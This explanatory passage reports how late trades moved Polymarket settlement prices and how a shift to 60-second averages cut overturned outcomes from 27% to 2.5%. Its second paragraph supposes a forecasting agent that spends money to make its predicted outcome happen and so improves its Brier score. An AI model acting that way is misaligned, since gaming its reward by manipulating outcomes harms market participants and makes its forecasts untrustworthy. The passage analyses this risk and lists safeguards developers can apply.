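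A rule change provided a better test. Polymarket began settling the contracts on average prices in August, and from 14 August it used a 60-second average. Trading in the last ten seconds could then move the settlement price only about a sixth as much. In the weeks before the change, large late trades against outcomes priced at 90% or more overturned 27% of those outcomes. That share fell to 2.5% afterwards, close to the 2.0% in normal periods. The extra late trading in close contests also disappeared, which is hard to explain if the traders had only been reacting to news or hedging other bets.

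A forecasting agent with access to money could gain in the same way without placing a bet. If it had forecast a 90% chance of a rise, making the rise certain would improve its expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.01. A human trader stops when moving the price would cost more than the bet could win. An agent rewarded only for its forecast would have no such limit unless its developers subtracted its spending from its reward. Outcomes are harder to move when forecasts cover longer periods or use average prices, but developers also have to control what the agent can buy, publish or change until its forecasts are settled.
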